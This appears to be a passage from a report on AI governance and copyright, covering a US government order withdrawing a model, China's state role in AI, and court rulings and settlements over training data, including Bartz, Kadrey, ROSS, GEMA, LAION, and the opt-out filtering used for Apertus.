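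Export controls can restrict an American company's products even at home. The law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends controlled technology abroad, and sometimes before it shares the technology with foreigners inside the United States. An online service with customers all over the world cannot easily separate them by nationality, so a rule about foreigners can also stop Americans from using a model.

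The June order is strong evidence that a government can stop a company from selling a model without owning the company. The Commerce Department owned no shares, but it took a leading model off the market for 19 days, which neither Anthropic's trust nor its founders are publicly known to have done. OpenAI's response suggests that a request may be enough once a government has shown it will use such a power.

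In this arrangement, the government supplies little beyond some testing and its permission, and it receives early access and something close to a veto. The company still owns the weights, pays for the chips and employs the staff. It also decides what to train next, which limits what the veto can achieve. Withdrawing a product from customers does not stop companies from using their best models internally, including to help build the next ones. A veto also cannot make a company do safety research that rivals could copy, or build models that have no market. A government that wanted those things would have to pay for them, require them by law or do the work itself.

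The new system also needs staff who understand the models. AIP reported that the government's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lost its director in July 2026, three months after he was appointed. Lockwood's point about recruitment therefore applies to regulators as well as builders, although testing a model takes far fewer people than training one.

Secrecy is a larger problem for legitimacy. In early November 2026 the administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Companies may not know what standard their models have to meet, and voters cannot tell whether officials are blocking dangerous models or punishing firms they dislike. Public ownership would not solve this, since governments can run projects in secret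 too. A law with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would help more.

Other countries have a different reason to want their own models. Switzerland or Japan could not have ordered Anthropic to restore its models in June, even if their hospitals and ministries had depended on them. An American official can interrupt a foreign government's access to an American model, but can't stop it from using weights it has already downloaded. This is probably the best argument for publicly built models outside the United States, and it holds even if those models are a year or two behind.

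### China's version

Companies build China's leading AI models, even though the government could take over those companies with much less legal trouble than the American government would face. China has also tried building models through a state-backed research institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In 2021 the academy presented Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3 (though it used only some of them on each token). The academy still does research, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and other companies have since overtaken it. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, which paid for its early work.

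The Chinese government supplies money, mostly for what model builders need. In 2024 it set up a third national fund for computer chips with ¥344 billion, about $47 billion, and in 2025 a fund for AI companies with ¥60 billion. Cities have also subsidised computing for start-ups. Lockwood thinks such public investment has worked better in China than it would in the United States, where he believes AI research advanced despite the government's investment. His view of the United States is hard to reconcile with ARPA's decades of support for the field, but it describes large language models more accurately, since American companies paid for those themselves.

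In return, the Chinese state gets models that businesses and officials across the country can use, and a great deal of control over them. Since August 2023 companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot or similar service that could influence opinion, and they must keep its answers within political limits. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the internet regulator had also told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, apparently to help Chinese chipmakers.

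The American and Chinese governments both leave companies to build frontier AI but keep the power to block what they release. China's rules are published and apply to every public service of the relevant kind, whereas the American order of 12 June was aimed at one company. But publishing rules does not make a regulator accountable, and Chinese companies have little hope of defeating their regulator in court. China's government has also occasionally bought very small stakes in companies. In 2021 it took 1 per cent of a subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which was enough for a seat on the subsidiary's board.

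## Copyright and training data when a company builds the model

Anyone who builds a frontier model needs trillions of words of text, and other people own the copyright in most of it. Copyright arises automatically when someone writes something original, so it covers blog posts as well as novels. In Europe and the United States it generally lasts until 70 years after the author's death. Owners can stop others from copying their wording but not from using the facts or ideas in it. AI companies have mostly copied text without asking, and owners have filed dozens of lawsuits over this in the United States alone.

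### How a company copies a book

Training a model on a book requires copying it, usually many times, and each copy is a possible infringement. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how Anthropic did this copying in his order in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025).

In early 2021 Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books that he knew were pirated. That June he downloaded at least five million more copies from LibGen, a pirate library, and in 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million from another. The company could have bought books, but Dario Amodei wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog". Anthropic later grew wary of pirated books, and in 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. Turvey asked some large publishers about licences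 but did not pursue the talks. His team instead bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, and contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

Anthropic had one digital library and planned to keep everything in it forever, including books it had decided not to train on. Hundreds of engineers could open the files. Storing a book can infringe copyright even if the company never trains a model on it.

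For each model, engineers chose some of the books and made a working copy of each. They then made a cleaned copy without page numbers and headers, and another with the text converted into tokens. The training software copied the tokenized version repeatedly. Anthropic said it could not practically estimate the total number of copies.

The finished model may itself contain copies of text it was trained on. If a passage appears often enough in the training data, the model may be able to reproduce it from its numerical weights, which engineers call memorisation. In 2025 researchers at Stanford and other universities tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on the first Harry Potter novel. For about 42 per cent of the book, the model could reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time. It had memorised much less of most other books.

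Finally, the model may give a user the memorised text. Anthropic put filtering software between Claude and its users, and the authors who sued the company did not allege that Claude had given anyone an infringing copy. The *New York Times* did accuse OpenAI of this in 2023, citing about a hundred examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages from its articles. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had used misleading prompts to get them. A company that sells access to a model can improve its filters after a complaint, but the developer of an open-weight model can't make people who download it use a filter.

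### The four factors

An American company accused of infringement can argue that its copying was fair use. The judge has to weigh four factors, which Congress wrote into the Copyright Act in 1976:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the copied work
3. how much of the work the user copied
4. the effect on the work's value or potential market

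A commercial purpose counts against fair use but does not rule it out. Judges usually care more about whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it serves a different purpose from the original. Google scanned millions of library books without permission, and in 2015 an appeals court found this to be fair use because Google let people search the books but showed them only snippets. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation, which had licensed a Warhol portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine. Warhol had based the portrait on a photograph that magazines could also license, so the two pictures served much the same purpose.

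Novels get more protection than factual works. Copying a whole book can still be fair if the purpose requires it.

Market harm is the hardest fair use factor to apply to AI. A model could reproduce a book for people who would otherwise have bought it, or write new books that compete with it. Training without payment also deprives the author of a licence fee, if companies would have paid one. Nearly everyone agrees that reproduced copies count as market harm, but judges have disagreed about competing books and lost licence fees.

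The company has to prove that its use of copyrighted work was fair, and the court's decision may come years after training. A company that wants to obey the law therefore has to guess how a court will rule.

### *Bartz*: fair training and an unlawful library

Alsup ruled in June 2025 on a request for summary judgment, which is a decision without a trial. He considered Anthropic's training, its scanned books and its pirated library separately:

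| Factor | Copies used in training | Books bought and scanned | Pirated library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | For Anthropic | For Anthropic | For the authors |
| Nature of the work | For the authors | For the authors | For the authors |
| Amount copied | For Anthropic | For Anthropic | For the authors |
| Market effect | For Anthropic | Neutral | For the authors |
| Result | Fair | Fair | Not fair |

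Alsup called the technology "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes". He compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write, which also produces competing authors without infringing anyone's copyright. He accepted that a market for training licences might develop, but held that the Copyright Act did not entitle authors to income from it.

Alsup allowed the scanning for a narrower reason. Anthropic had bought each printed book and destroyed it after scanning, so it still had only one copy, which it did not share outside the company. The pirated books, however, had replaced copies Anthropic could have bought. Alsup did not accept that later training excused the theft, since the company had kept books it never meant to train on. He doubted that anyone could justify pirating a book that was on sale, even if they deleted the copy right after training, but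 he did not have to decide that point.

The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, called the ruling a mixed decision. If other judges follow it, a company can lawfully train on a book by buying and scanning a used copy, without paying the author. Alsup stressed that the case would have been different if Claude had given users infringing text.

### *Kadrey*: competition from machine-written books

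Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, also ruled for an AI company but disagreed with much of Alsup's reasoning. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training Llama on their books, and in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025) Chhabria found Meta's use fair on the evidence before him. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that he rejected the comparison with students because a teacher helps a limited number of people to write, whereas one model can produce any number of books.

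Chhabria thought this flood of new work could count as market harm even if no AI-written book copied anyone's wording. Lawyers call this kind of harm market dilution. He expected well-known authors to survive the competition, but wrote that AI books could "very well prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed", as Publishers Weekly reported. He also thought authors with better evidence would often win.

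The thirteen plaintiffs had barely raised the argument, and Meta had data showing that Llama had not affected their sales. According to Mass Law Blog, future plaintiffs would have to prove that the particular model can write full-length works in the same genre as their books, that those works reach the market in large numbers, and that readers choose them over the plaintiffs' books. This will be hard to show because machine-written books on sale rarely reveal which company's model wrote them.

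Chhabria was also more lenient about piracy. He judged Meta's downloads by their eventual purpose, training, and found that they were fair use too. He postponed ruling on a claim that Meta had shared parts of the books with other people on the file-sharing network while downloading them.

Copyright has not usually protected authors from competitors who do not copy their words, which supports Alsup's view. But Chhabria is right that the comparison with schoolchildren ignores scale. If other courts accept dilution, a company's liability may depend on the kind of text it copies. Machine-written novels could displace human ones quite easily, but a model trained on a chemistry paper is unlikely to reduce demand for it.

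### *Ross*: copying a competitor

The first American appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the AI company, ROSS Intelligence, though its model did not write text. Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded ROSS to build a search engine for lawyers (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*). It answered questions with passages from court opinions, which nobody owns. Contractors wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, each pairing a legal question with good and bad answers. They based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. ROSS advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

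On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that copying 2,243 of these headnotes was not fair use. ROSS had argued that its customers never saw them. According to the consultant Markus Brinsa in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026), the court answered that both companies used the headnotes to help people find the law, so training on them did not give them a new purpose. ROSS could have written its questions from about ten million free court opinions but used the headnotes because they were convenient, and the court wrote that "unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

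According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the trial judge had found for ROSS on the nature of the work and the amount copied. The appeals court agreed only on the nature of the work. But the trial judge had also counted harm to Thomson Reuters' chance to license its data for training against ROSS, according to another firm, Frankfurt Kurnit. Four months after that ruling, Alsup refused to count that kind of loss.

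Lawyers disagree about how much the Third Circuit's ruling in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS matters for chatbots. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, argues that the court's reasoning also threatens chatbot developers (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). Dave Hansen of Authors Alliance, which favours wider access to writing, thinks the court misapplied the law and harmed fair use (*Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, 2026). The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expected others to test its reasoning almost at once, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

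ROSS copied from a direct competitor to build a substitute, whereas a general chatbot has many uses. Asking a chatbot for the day's news is much like using a newspaper, but people also ask it to do unrelated things, such as fix a spreadsheet. The court's remark about convenience is probably a bigger threat to AI companies. Alsup accepted that Anthropic could have trained without the authors' books, by paying staff to write examples and running more training, and still found the copying reasonable. A judge who applied the Third Circuit's standard strictly might disagree. The Third Circuit's decisions bind federal trial courts in Delaware, where plaintiffs can often sue AI companies because many are incorporated there.

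### OpenAI and the position in December 2026

The most important pending case combines lawsuits before a judge in New York by the *New York Times*, other news organisations and groups of authors against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works. In September, Microsoft asked for a ruling that training on books and news is fair use (Law360, *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*). The news organisations replied in October that the companies wanted to copy entire articles freely (Law360, *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*). The judge had not ruled by early November and appears not to have ruled by early December.

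Many outsiders have sent the judge their views. OpenAI published extracts from 20 filings that support it, including some from library associations, law professors and the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures. Rijo points out that OpenAI did not mention any filings on the other side. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies that supports OpenAI, argues in *AI and Copyrights* (2026) that the case is the best opportunity yet to settle the question. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supported neither party. It thinks training was probably fair, but ChatGPT probably infringes copyright when it fetches a web page and reproduces it in an answer.

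The United States government has taken more than one position, in documents that do not bind the courts. In May 2025 the Copyright Office, which advises Congress, published a report concluding that some training may be fair use and some may not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026). The Office thought non-commercial research was likely to be fair if the model did not reproduce the works. It thought a company went too far if it copied huge numbers of works, especially from pirated sources, to produce competing ones. It also accepted the dilution argument, weeks before Chhabria did. President Trump dismissed the head of the Office the day after it released the report. In September 2026 the Justice Department supported OpenAI and Microsoft, telling the judge that training should not expose developers to broad liability, according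 to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

Two trial judges have ruled, for different reasons, that training language models was fair use, and one appeals court has ruled that training a search tool was not. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) concluded in November that the question was still open. Anthropic's deputy general counsel said in July that fair use for training on books "remains the law today", but a trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges. Whoever loses in New York will almost certainly appeal, so a final answer is probably years away.

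### Munich and London: does the model contain the work?

In November 2025, two European courts considered whether AI models memorise the works they are trained on. Alsup did not need to settle this question, because he assumed in the authors' favour that Claude's models had memorised their books.

In Munich, the German music-rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced almost word for word in response to simple requests. The court concluded that the model's parameters contained the lyrics and that the model was therefore an unauthorised copy. It also held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the outputs. The court read the EU's exception for text and data mining as covering copying for analysis but not lasting copies inside a model, so the exception did not protect OpenAI.

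A week earlier, the High Court in London had mostly rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its complaint about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by offering the model there. The judge disagreed because the model did not store Getty's photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim about early versions of the model, which sometimes added Getty's watermark to the pictures they generated.

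The two courts applied different laws to different evidence. GEMA could show that the model recited lyrics, but Getty had no comparable proof for photographs. A court might therefore treat a model as a copy of the few works it has memorised, but not of the millions of others in its training data.

If a model counts as a copy, everyone who downloads its weights makes another one. The London case shows the advantage of choosing where to train. A company can rent chips in a country with permissive copyright laws, which is harder for a national laboratory or a university.

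### What the Anthropic settlement cost

Alsup had left the damages for pirated books to a trial, but Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 per book, before the trial began. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the agreement covers more than 482,000 books.

An American copyright owner who registered a work in time can ask for statutory damages without proving any loss. They normally run from $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate. For 482,000 books, the possible totals were:

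| Amount per book | Total |
|---|---|
| $750, the normal minimum | $362 million |
| $3,100, the settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000, the normal maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for deliberate infringement | $72 billion |

Anthropic paid about four times the minimum statutory damages per book and 2 per cent of the maximum. A jury probably would not have awarded the maximum for every book, but a company that knew its sources were pirated had little reason to expect the minimum.

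The settlement covered far fewer works than the seven million copies Anthropic had downloaded, because many copies were duplicates and the class included only owners of books with a standard identification number and a timely registration at the US Copyright Office. Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) puts the potential damages at hundreds of billions of dollars, which would require more books than were on the final list.

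Another judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, approved the settlement in July 2026 and rejected objections that it was too small. She awarded the owners' lawyers more than $101 million, which leaves about $2,900 per book. Authors often have to share this with their publishers. By then, owners had claimed about 91 per cent of the books, and some authors and publishers had opted out to sue on their own.

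Buying the books would have cost far less than the settlement. If we guess that a used copy and its scanning cost $20, Anthropic could have acquired all 482,000 for under $10 million, about 1/150 of what it paid. Anthropic could afford the settlement, since it takes in $1.5 billion in about eight days at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. But even the statutory minimum of $362 million would be about thirty times the chip cost of training Apertus.

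The same calculation explains why OpenAI's case is so important to both sides. For 10.8 million works, damages would range from $8.1 billion to $1.6 trillion. The actual amount would probably be much smaller, since a court could treat a whole newspaper issue as one work, but even a small fraction of the upper figure would be a serious problem for OpenAI.

### What companies pay for licences

Many companies now pay for some of their text. They rarely publish the terms, so most of the known prices come from press reports:

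| Buyer | Seller | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | News Corp, owner of the *Wall Street Journal* | Over $250 million for five years (2024) |
| Google | Reddit, a discussion site | About $60 million a year (2024) |
| Amazon | *New York Times* | $20 million to $25 million a year (2025) |
| Microsoft | HarperCollins, a book publisher | $5,000 per book for three years (2024) |

These payments often buy more than the right to train. A licence also removes one potential plaintiff. News licences typically let the company show extracts or summaries in its answers, and showing them is legally riskier than training if the Wikimedia Foundation is right. Reddit can supply new posts quickly and in a convenient form.

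At HarperCollins's price, licensing the 482,000 books for three years would cost $2.4 billion, considerably more than the settlement. The price also shows why companies resist a general duty to buy licences. For a book of 100,000 words, $5,000 is five cents a word, and at that rate the 11 trillion words used to train a model like Apertus would cost $550 billion. Ordinary web pages would be much cheaper than books, but someone would still have to find and pay millions of owners.

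Finding the right owner is difficult even for books. Publishers Weekly reports that Meta first tried to license books from publishers. According to Chhabria's order, publishers often lacked the necessary rights, so Meta would have had to approach authors one by one. Anthropic told Alsup that the cost of such bargaining would exceed the benefit. Organisations that license on behalf of many owners, as GEMA does for music, could reduce this cost.

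### Who can afford the risk

These rules give large companies an advantage over smaller builders. A large company can buy and scan a million books, sign a contract with News Corp and keep lawyers on several cases for years. One year of the News Corp licence, at $50 million, would cost more than four training runs like that of Apertus. A small builder may fail before any court decides whether it did anything wrong. ROSS closed in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, and the appeals court ruled five years later. ROSS would have lost anyway, but a start-up with a good defence could run out of money just as quickly.

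The opposing view is that copyright law is hardest on large companies, because they have money and sell products. Commercial use counts against them, and a popular product is more likely to damage an author's market. Lawyers who take a share of the winnings prefer defendants who can pay, so they have little reason to sue over a free research model. On this view, the lawsuits reduce the companies' lead, since they have to pay for text that a non-commercial builder could often use for free.

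The size of the awards supports this argument, but a builder that charges nothing can still be liable. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, lent scanned books online for free. In 2024 an appeals court accepted that the lending was non-commercial but ruled that it was not fair use, because the scans served the same purpose as the publishers' own e-books. A free model that reproduced novels would have a similar problem. The minimum award of $750 per work also normally applies even if the builder has no income.

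Companies will probably face the largest copyright bills, but much smaller ones could ruin other builders. A small builder can leave out legally risky text and accept a weaker model, or train on it and hope that nobody sues. Copyright is still unlikely to be the main reason that companies dominate frontier AI, because computing costs far more. It matters more to start-ups and public consortiums that can afford a training run of $10 million or $100 million but not a lawsuit afterwards.

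## Copyright, privacy and training data when a university or a government builds the model

Universities and governments need the same text as companies but often work under different rules. A European university can copy works for research even if the owners object, and the United States government can copy works first and pay for them later. These privileges have gaps that affect the public release of a model. Governments also face stricter privacy rules than companies do.

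### The two European exceptions

The European Union settled its rules on text and data mining before most people had heard of language models. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) defines such mining as any automated analysis of digital text and data that generates information, such as patterns and trends. It requires every member state to allow copying for this purpose under two exceptions to copyright:

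| | Research exception (Article 3) | General exception (Article 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations, libraries, archives and museums | Anyone |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any |
| Access to the work | Must be lawful | Must be lawful |
| Can the owner refuse? | No, and a contract that forbids mining is unenforceable | Yes; for online works, in a machine-readable form |
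| Keeping the copies | For research, including checking results, in secure storage | As long as the mining requires |
| Computer programs | Not covered | Covered |

Lawful access includes free web pages and journals the university subscribes to. A university could therefore mine every journal in its library, even if the subscription contract prohibited mining. A company with the same subscription would have to obey the contract. But a publisher does not have to give a university anything it has not paid for, and can limit downloads as far as necessary to protect its servers.

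The research exception omits software, so a university that wants to train on program code needs a licence or has to respect opt-outs like everyone else. Neither exception allows anyone to publish the copies. This is a problem for fully open projects, which usually take less legal risk by publishing instructions for rebuilding their data than by publishing the text itself.

To qualify as a research organisation, a university, institute or other body must have research, or teaching that includes research, as its primary goal. It must also be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. A company can fund the research, join as a partner and supply the software. But the body does not qualify if a company has decisive influence over it, for example as a shareholder, and can get preferential access to the results.

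Content owners' right to refuse data mining seriously limits companies. Wolters Kluwer's 2019 commentary *The New Copyright Directive* warned that this right left commercial miners dependent on content owners, some of whom already sold mining as a service.

### LAION in the German courts

The leading case on these exceptions concerns LAION, a German non-profit association that gives away a dataset for training image generators. The dataset contains 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a description. In 2021 LAION downloaded the images and used software to check that the descriptions matched. One of the images was by the photographer Robert Kneschke, whose picture agency's website prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Kneschke sued to stop LAION from copying his work.

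Photographer Robert Kneschke has lost his copyright case against LAION in two Hamburg courts. In September 2024 the regional court ruled that the research exception covered LAION's download of his picture. According to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law firm's blog, offering the dataset free to scientists was enough to qualify, even if LAION did no further research with it. In December 2025 the higher regional court agreed, and added that the general exception for text and data mining also protected LAION, because comparing a picture with its description is a way of extracting information.

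The two courts disagreed about the agency's notice. The regional court thought plain English would generally be enough to opt out. The higher court required a notice that a machine could understand, and Kneschke had not shown that software could interpret the agency's notice in 2021. Today's language models can easily interpret it, so the same notice might be valid against a company that collects images now, but it makes no difference under the research exception.

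Neither ruling settled whether training a model counts as mining. According to an announcement by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, reproduced in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), the Hamburg judges did not need to decide this because LAION's comparison was already enough. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* reads the ruling more broadly, as rejecting any interpretation that would exclude AI training. The judges may well have expressed that opinion, but the case did not depend on it.

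The Federal Court heard Kneschke's appeal on 3 September 2026. His lawyer argued that mining means analysing large amounts of data, whereas LAION had compared one picture at a time with one text. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. The presiding judge pointed out that the court would have to refer any open question of European law to the EU's Court of Justice. Six days later, Preiss (2026) reported in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* that the court was poised to make a referral. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date of the decision, but a referral would delay the final answer well beyond that.

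The Court of Justice already has one case about generative AI, in which a Hungarian publisher is suing Google over its Gemini chatbot. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Maciej Szpunar advised the court in November that the questions about training were hypothetical, because nothing suggested that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. He addressed them anyway, but warned that some of his views were provisional. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) summarises his conclusion that the general exception normally covers training, but not on text from obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries. The court often follows such advice but is not bound by it. Since both exceptions use the same definition of mining, a similar ruling would help universities too.

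The Munich judgment against OpenAI (Gesetze Bayern, 2025) is less encouraging for universities, because the court did not extend the general exception to memorised text. A university that published a model containing memorised song lyrics could be in the same position as OpenAI. The research exception might not help, because it allows copying for research but does not mention distribution to the public.

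### Companies and research datasets

Companies can benefit from copying that the law allows only research bodies to do. In 2022 the technology writer Andy Baio called this "AI data laundering". His main example was Stability AI, which had helped pay for the computing of LAION, a non-profit, and then used LAION's dataset to train Stable Diffusion. He suggested that if the research exception protected LAION, a company could use the data while a non-profit took responsibility for collecting it.

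The limit on company influence does little to prevent this, because it stops a controlling company from getting the results before others but doesn't stop a non-profit from giving them to everyone. The higher court in Hamburg accepted that making LAION's data open meant commercial developers could use it too. Radeisen and Suilmann wrote in *Landmark Court Decision in the EU* that the earlier ruling might help researchers and industry cooperate on AI training.

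LAION's dataset contains only links. A company that trains on it has to download the images itself, so it needs its own legal basis and must respect valid opt-outs. The copyright exceptions do not allow a research body to save the company that step by distributing the images.

The finished model is probably the bigger loophole. If a university trained a model on articles whose publishers had opted out, then released the weights, a company could build a product on them without copying any articles, provided the weights themselves did not count as copies. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this by requiring anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, even free of charge, to have a policy for complying with copyright law, including opt-outs. Models developed solely for scientific research are exempt, but a model released for businesses to use would be hard to describe that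 way.

### American universities and state immunity

The United States has no comparable exception for mining, so its universities depend on fair use, as companies do. Non-commercial research is easier to defend than a commercial product, but universities and companies differ more in what they risk if a court decides that their copying was unfair.

States are normally immune from lawsuits for money in federal court, and most state universities count as part of the state. Congress tried to remove this immunity for copyright in 1990, but the Supreme Court unanimously held that law invalid in *Allen v. Cooper* (2020). The case arose after North Carolina posted online some of Frederick Allen's footage of divers recovering Blackbeard's ship. The Court ruled that the power to grant copyrights did not let Congress override the states' immunity, and that Congress had found too little evidence of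 deliberate infringement by states to justify so broad a law. Congress could pass a narrower law based on better evidence, but for now a state university can usually infringe copyright without paying damages.

Copyright owners can still ask a court to order university officials to stop infringing. Three academic publishers did this in 2008 over book extracts that Georgia State University had put online for students. The case lasted twelve years, and in 2020 the judge found infringement in 10 of the 48 instances still in dispute. An order to stop distributing a model could harm a university far more than a dispute over course readings, because the university might lose the benefit of an entire training run.

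Private universities such as Stanford and MIT have no immunity, but a court must waive statutory damages if staff at a non-profit educational institution copy a work with reasonable grounds to think this is fair use. Copyright owners can then recover only the losses or profits they can prove. Two trial judges have found it fair to train language models on books, so a university could probably show reasonable grounds for copying books it had bought, though this would be harder for pirated books. The waiver covers only making copies, so it might not help a university that distributed a model containing copies of the works.

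Since 2021, American academics have also been allowed to break the digital locks on e-books they lawfully hold in order to mine them for scholarly research, if they keep the copies secure. Companies do not have this permission, and a state university's immunity does not protect them either. A company that downloads an infringing dataset from a state university makes its own copies and can be sued for them.

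### How Apertus handled opt-outs

Apertus's builders respected opt-outs even though they were in Switzerland, outside the EU. They wanted businesses to be able to use the model, and designed its data filters to comply with the EU's AI Act. Since 2020, Swiss law has had its own exception for copying in scientific research, with no right to opt out. *Training von KI-Modellen und Urheberrecht* (Thouvenin, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) reports that how far Swiss copyright law allows AI training is still disputed.

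Website owners usually opt out through a file called robots.txt, which lists the automated programs, or crawlers, they do not want on their pages. People who build datasets of web text typically follow only the version of the file that was in place when the crawler visited. If a newspaper first blocked AI crawlers in 2024, articles collected before then stay in the dataset.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues applied the opt-outs retroactively. They ranked websites by how much text they contributed, then took the top million in English and the top million in other languages. In January 2025 they downloaded the robots.txt file of every site they could still reach. If a site blocked the AI crawlers on their list, they removed all its text from crawls going back to 2013. This removed about 8 per cent of the English text and 4 per cent of the text in other languages. If they could not find a site's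 robots.txt file, they kept the site's text.

Removing websites that opt out follows the wishes of their owners, who may not own the copyright in what they publish, and it misses copies on other sites. The Apertus leaders and colleagues searched a related dataset for 50-token sequences that also appeared on the *New York Times* website. After they removed the sites that had opted out, the share of documents with a match fell only from 0.354 to 0.267 per cent, and many of the remaining matches came from republished articles.

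The team also tried to stop Apertus from memorising the text that remained by using Goldfish loss, a technique that ignores the model's errors on about 2 per cent of tokens. The preceding words determine which tokens are skipped, so a repeated passage has the same gaps each time and the model is less likely to learn it in full. The team tested this by inserting passages from old books into the training data up to 128 times. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that the technique effectively prevented word-for-word recall without making the model worse at its tasks. If other courts follow the Munich judgment, this may protect a public builder better than a filter on the model's answers, which people who download the weights can leave out.

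### What compliance costs in performance

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tried to measure what a model loses when its builders respect opt-outs. They trained small models of 1.5 billion parameters on three versions of a dataset of educational web pages. Each model saw 100 billion tokens and then took ten standard tests:

| Training data | Text removed | Average score |
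|---|---|---|
| Everything | None | 42.5 |
| Without sites that had opted out | 8% | 42.8 |
| Also without 1,158 news publishers | About 12% | 42.6 |

The compliant model did no worse on average, but some of the scores were close to what guessing would produce. On CommonsenseQA, where each question has five possible answers, the models scored 20 to 21 per cent. On Winogrande, which asks what a word such as "it" refers to and gives two possible answers, the unfiltered model scored 52.2 per cent and the compliant one 57.5. Without Winogrande, the unfiltered model would be ahead by 0.3 points on average. Neither difference is large enough to mean much, so the results show only that any effect on general ability was small at this scale.

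Fan and colleagues found clearer losses in particular subjects. The compliant model was worse at questions based on tables and lists and at rejecting altered facts. In a separate experiment, they took a compliant model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, with and without medical sites that had opted out. Including those sites raised its score on a test of biomedical research questions from 61.4 to 63.0 and on a test of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. The sites had made little difference in a shorter experiment that used 100 billion tokens in total. This may mean that larger or longer-trained models lose more from missing specialist text, though two training lengths are too few to establish a trend.

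The experiment also leaves out some of the ways that respecting opt-outs could weaken a model. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so the scores do not show the effect of having less text overall. Even the "everything" version came from a crawler that respected the opt-outs in place at each visit. More websites have been opting out since 2023, and the 8 per cent loss dates from January 2025. The three leaders of Apertus supervised the study and had reason to hope that compliance would do little harm to performance, though they published the medical losses too.

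The study did not test removing books, a question that is much more important after the *Bartz* case. Javier de la Rosa and colleagues tested the effect of books on Norwegian models in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024). Adding copyrighted books and newspapers tended to improve the models, but fiction seemed to make them worse. The effect could differ in English, which has far more free text to replace the missing books.

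A builder can also avoid the copyright problem by training only on text that is in the public domain or under an open licence. In 2025 Nikhil Kandpal, Brian Lester and colleagues collected 8 terabytes of such text in a dataset called the Common Pile. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, and these performed about as well as Meta's Llama models of that size from 2023. At roughly four bytes per token, 8 terabytes is 2 trillion tokens before filtering, while Apertus used 15 trillion. The supply of such text is probably too small for a frontier model unless its builders repeat the text many times or add a lot of synthetic data.

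### The American government can copy first and pay later

The United States government can use copyrighted text without the owner's permission if it is willing to pay. Under section 1498(b) of the U.S. Code's *Patent and copyright cases*, an owner whose copyright the government infringes can sue only the United States, and only in the Court of Federal Claims. The court can award "reasonable and entire compensation", including the minimum statutory damages, but it cannot order the government to stop. The copyright scholar William Patry explains in KEI's *Willam Patry on U.S. government use of copyrighted works* that until 1960 the government's immunity seemed to rule out even compensation.

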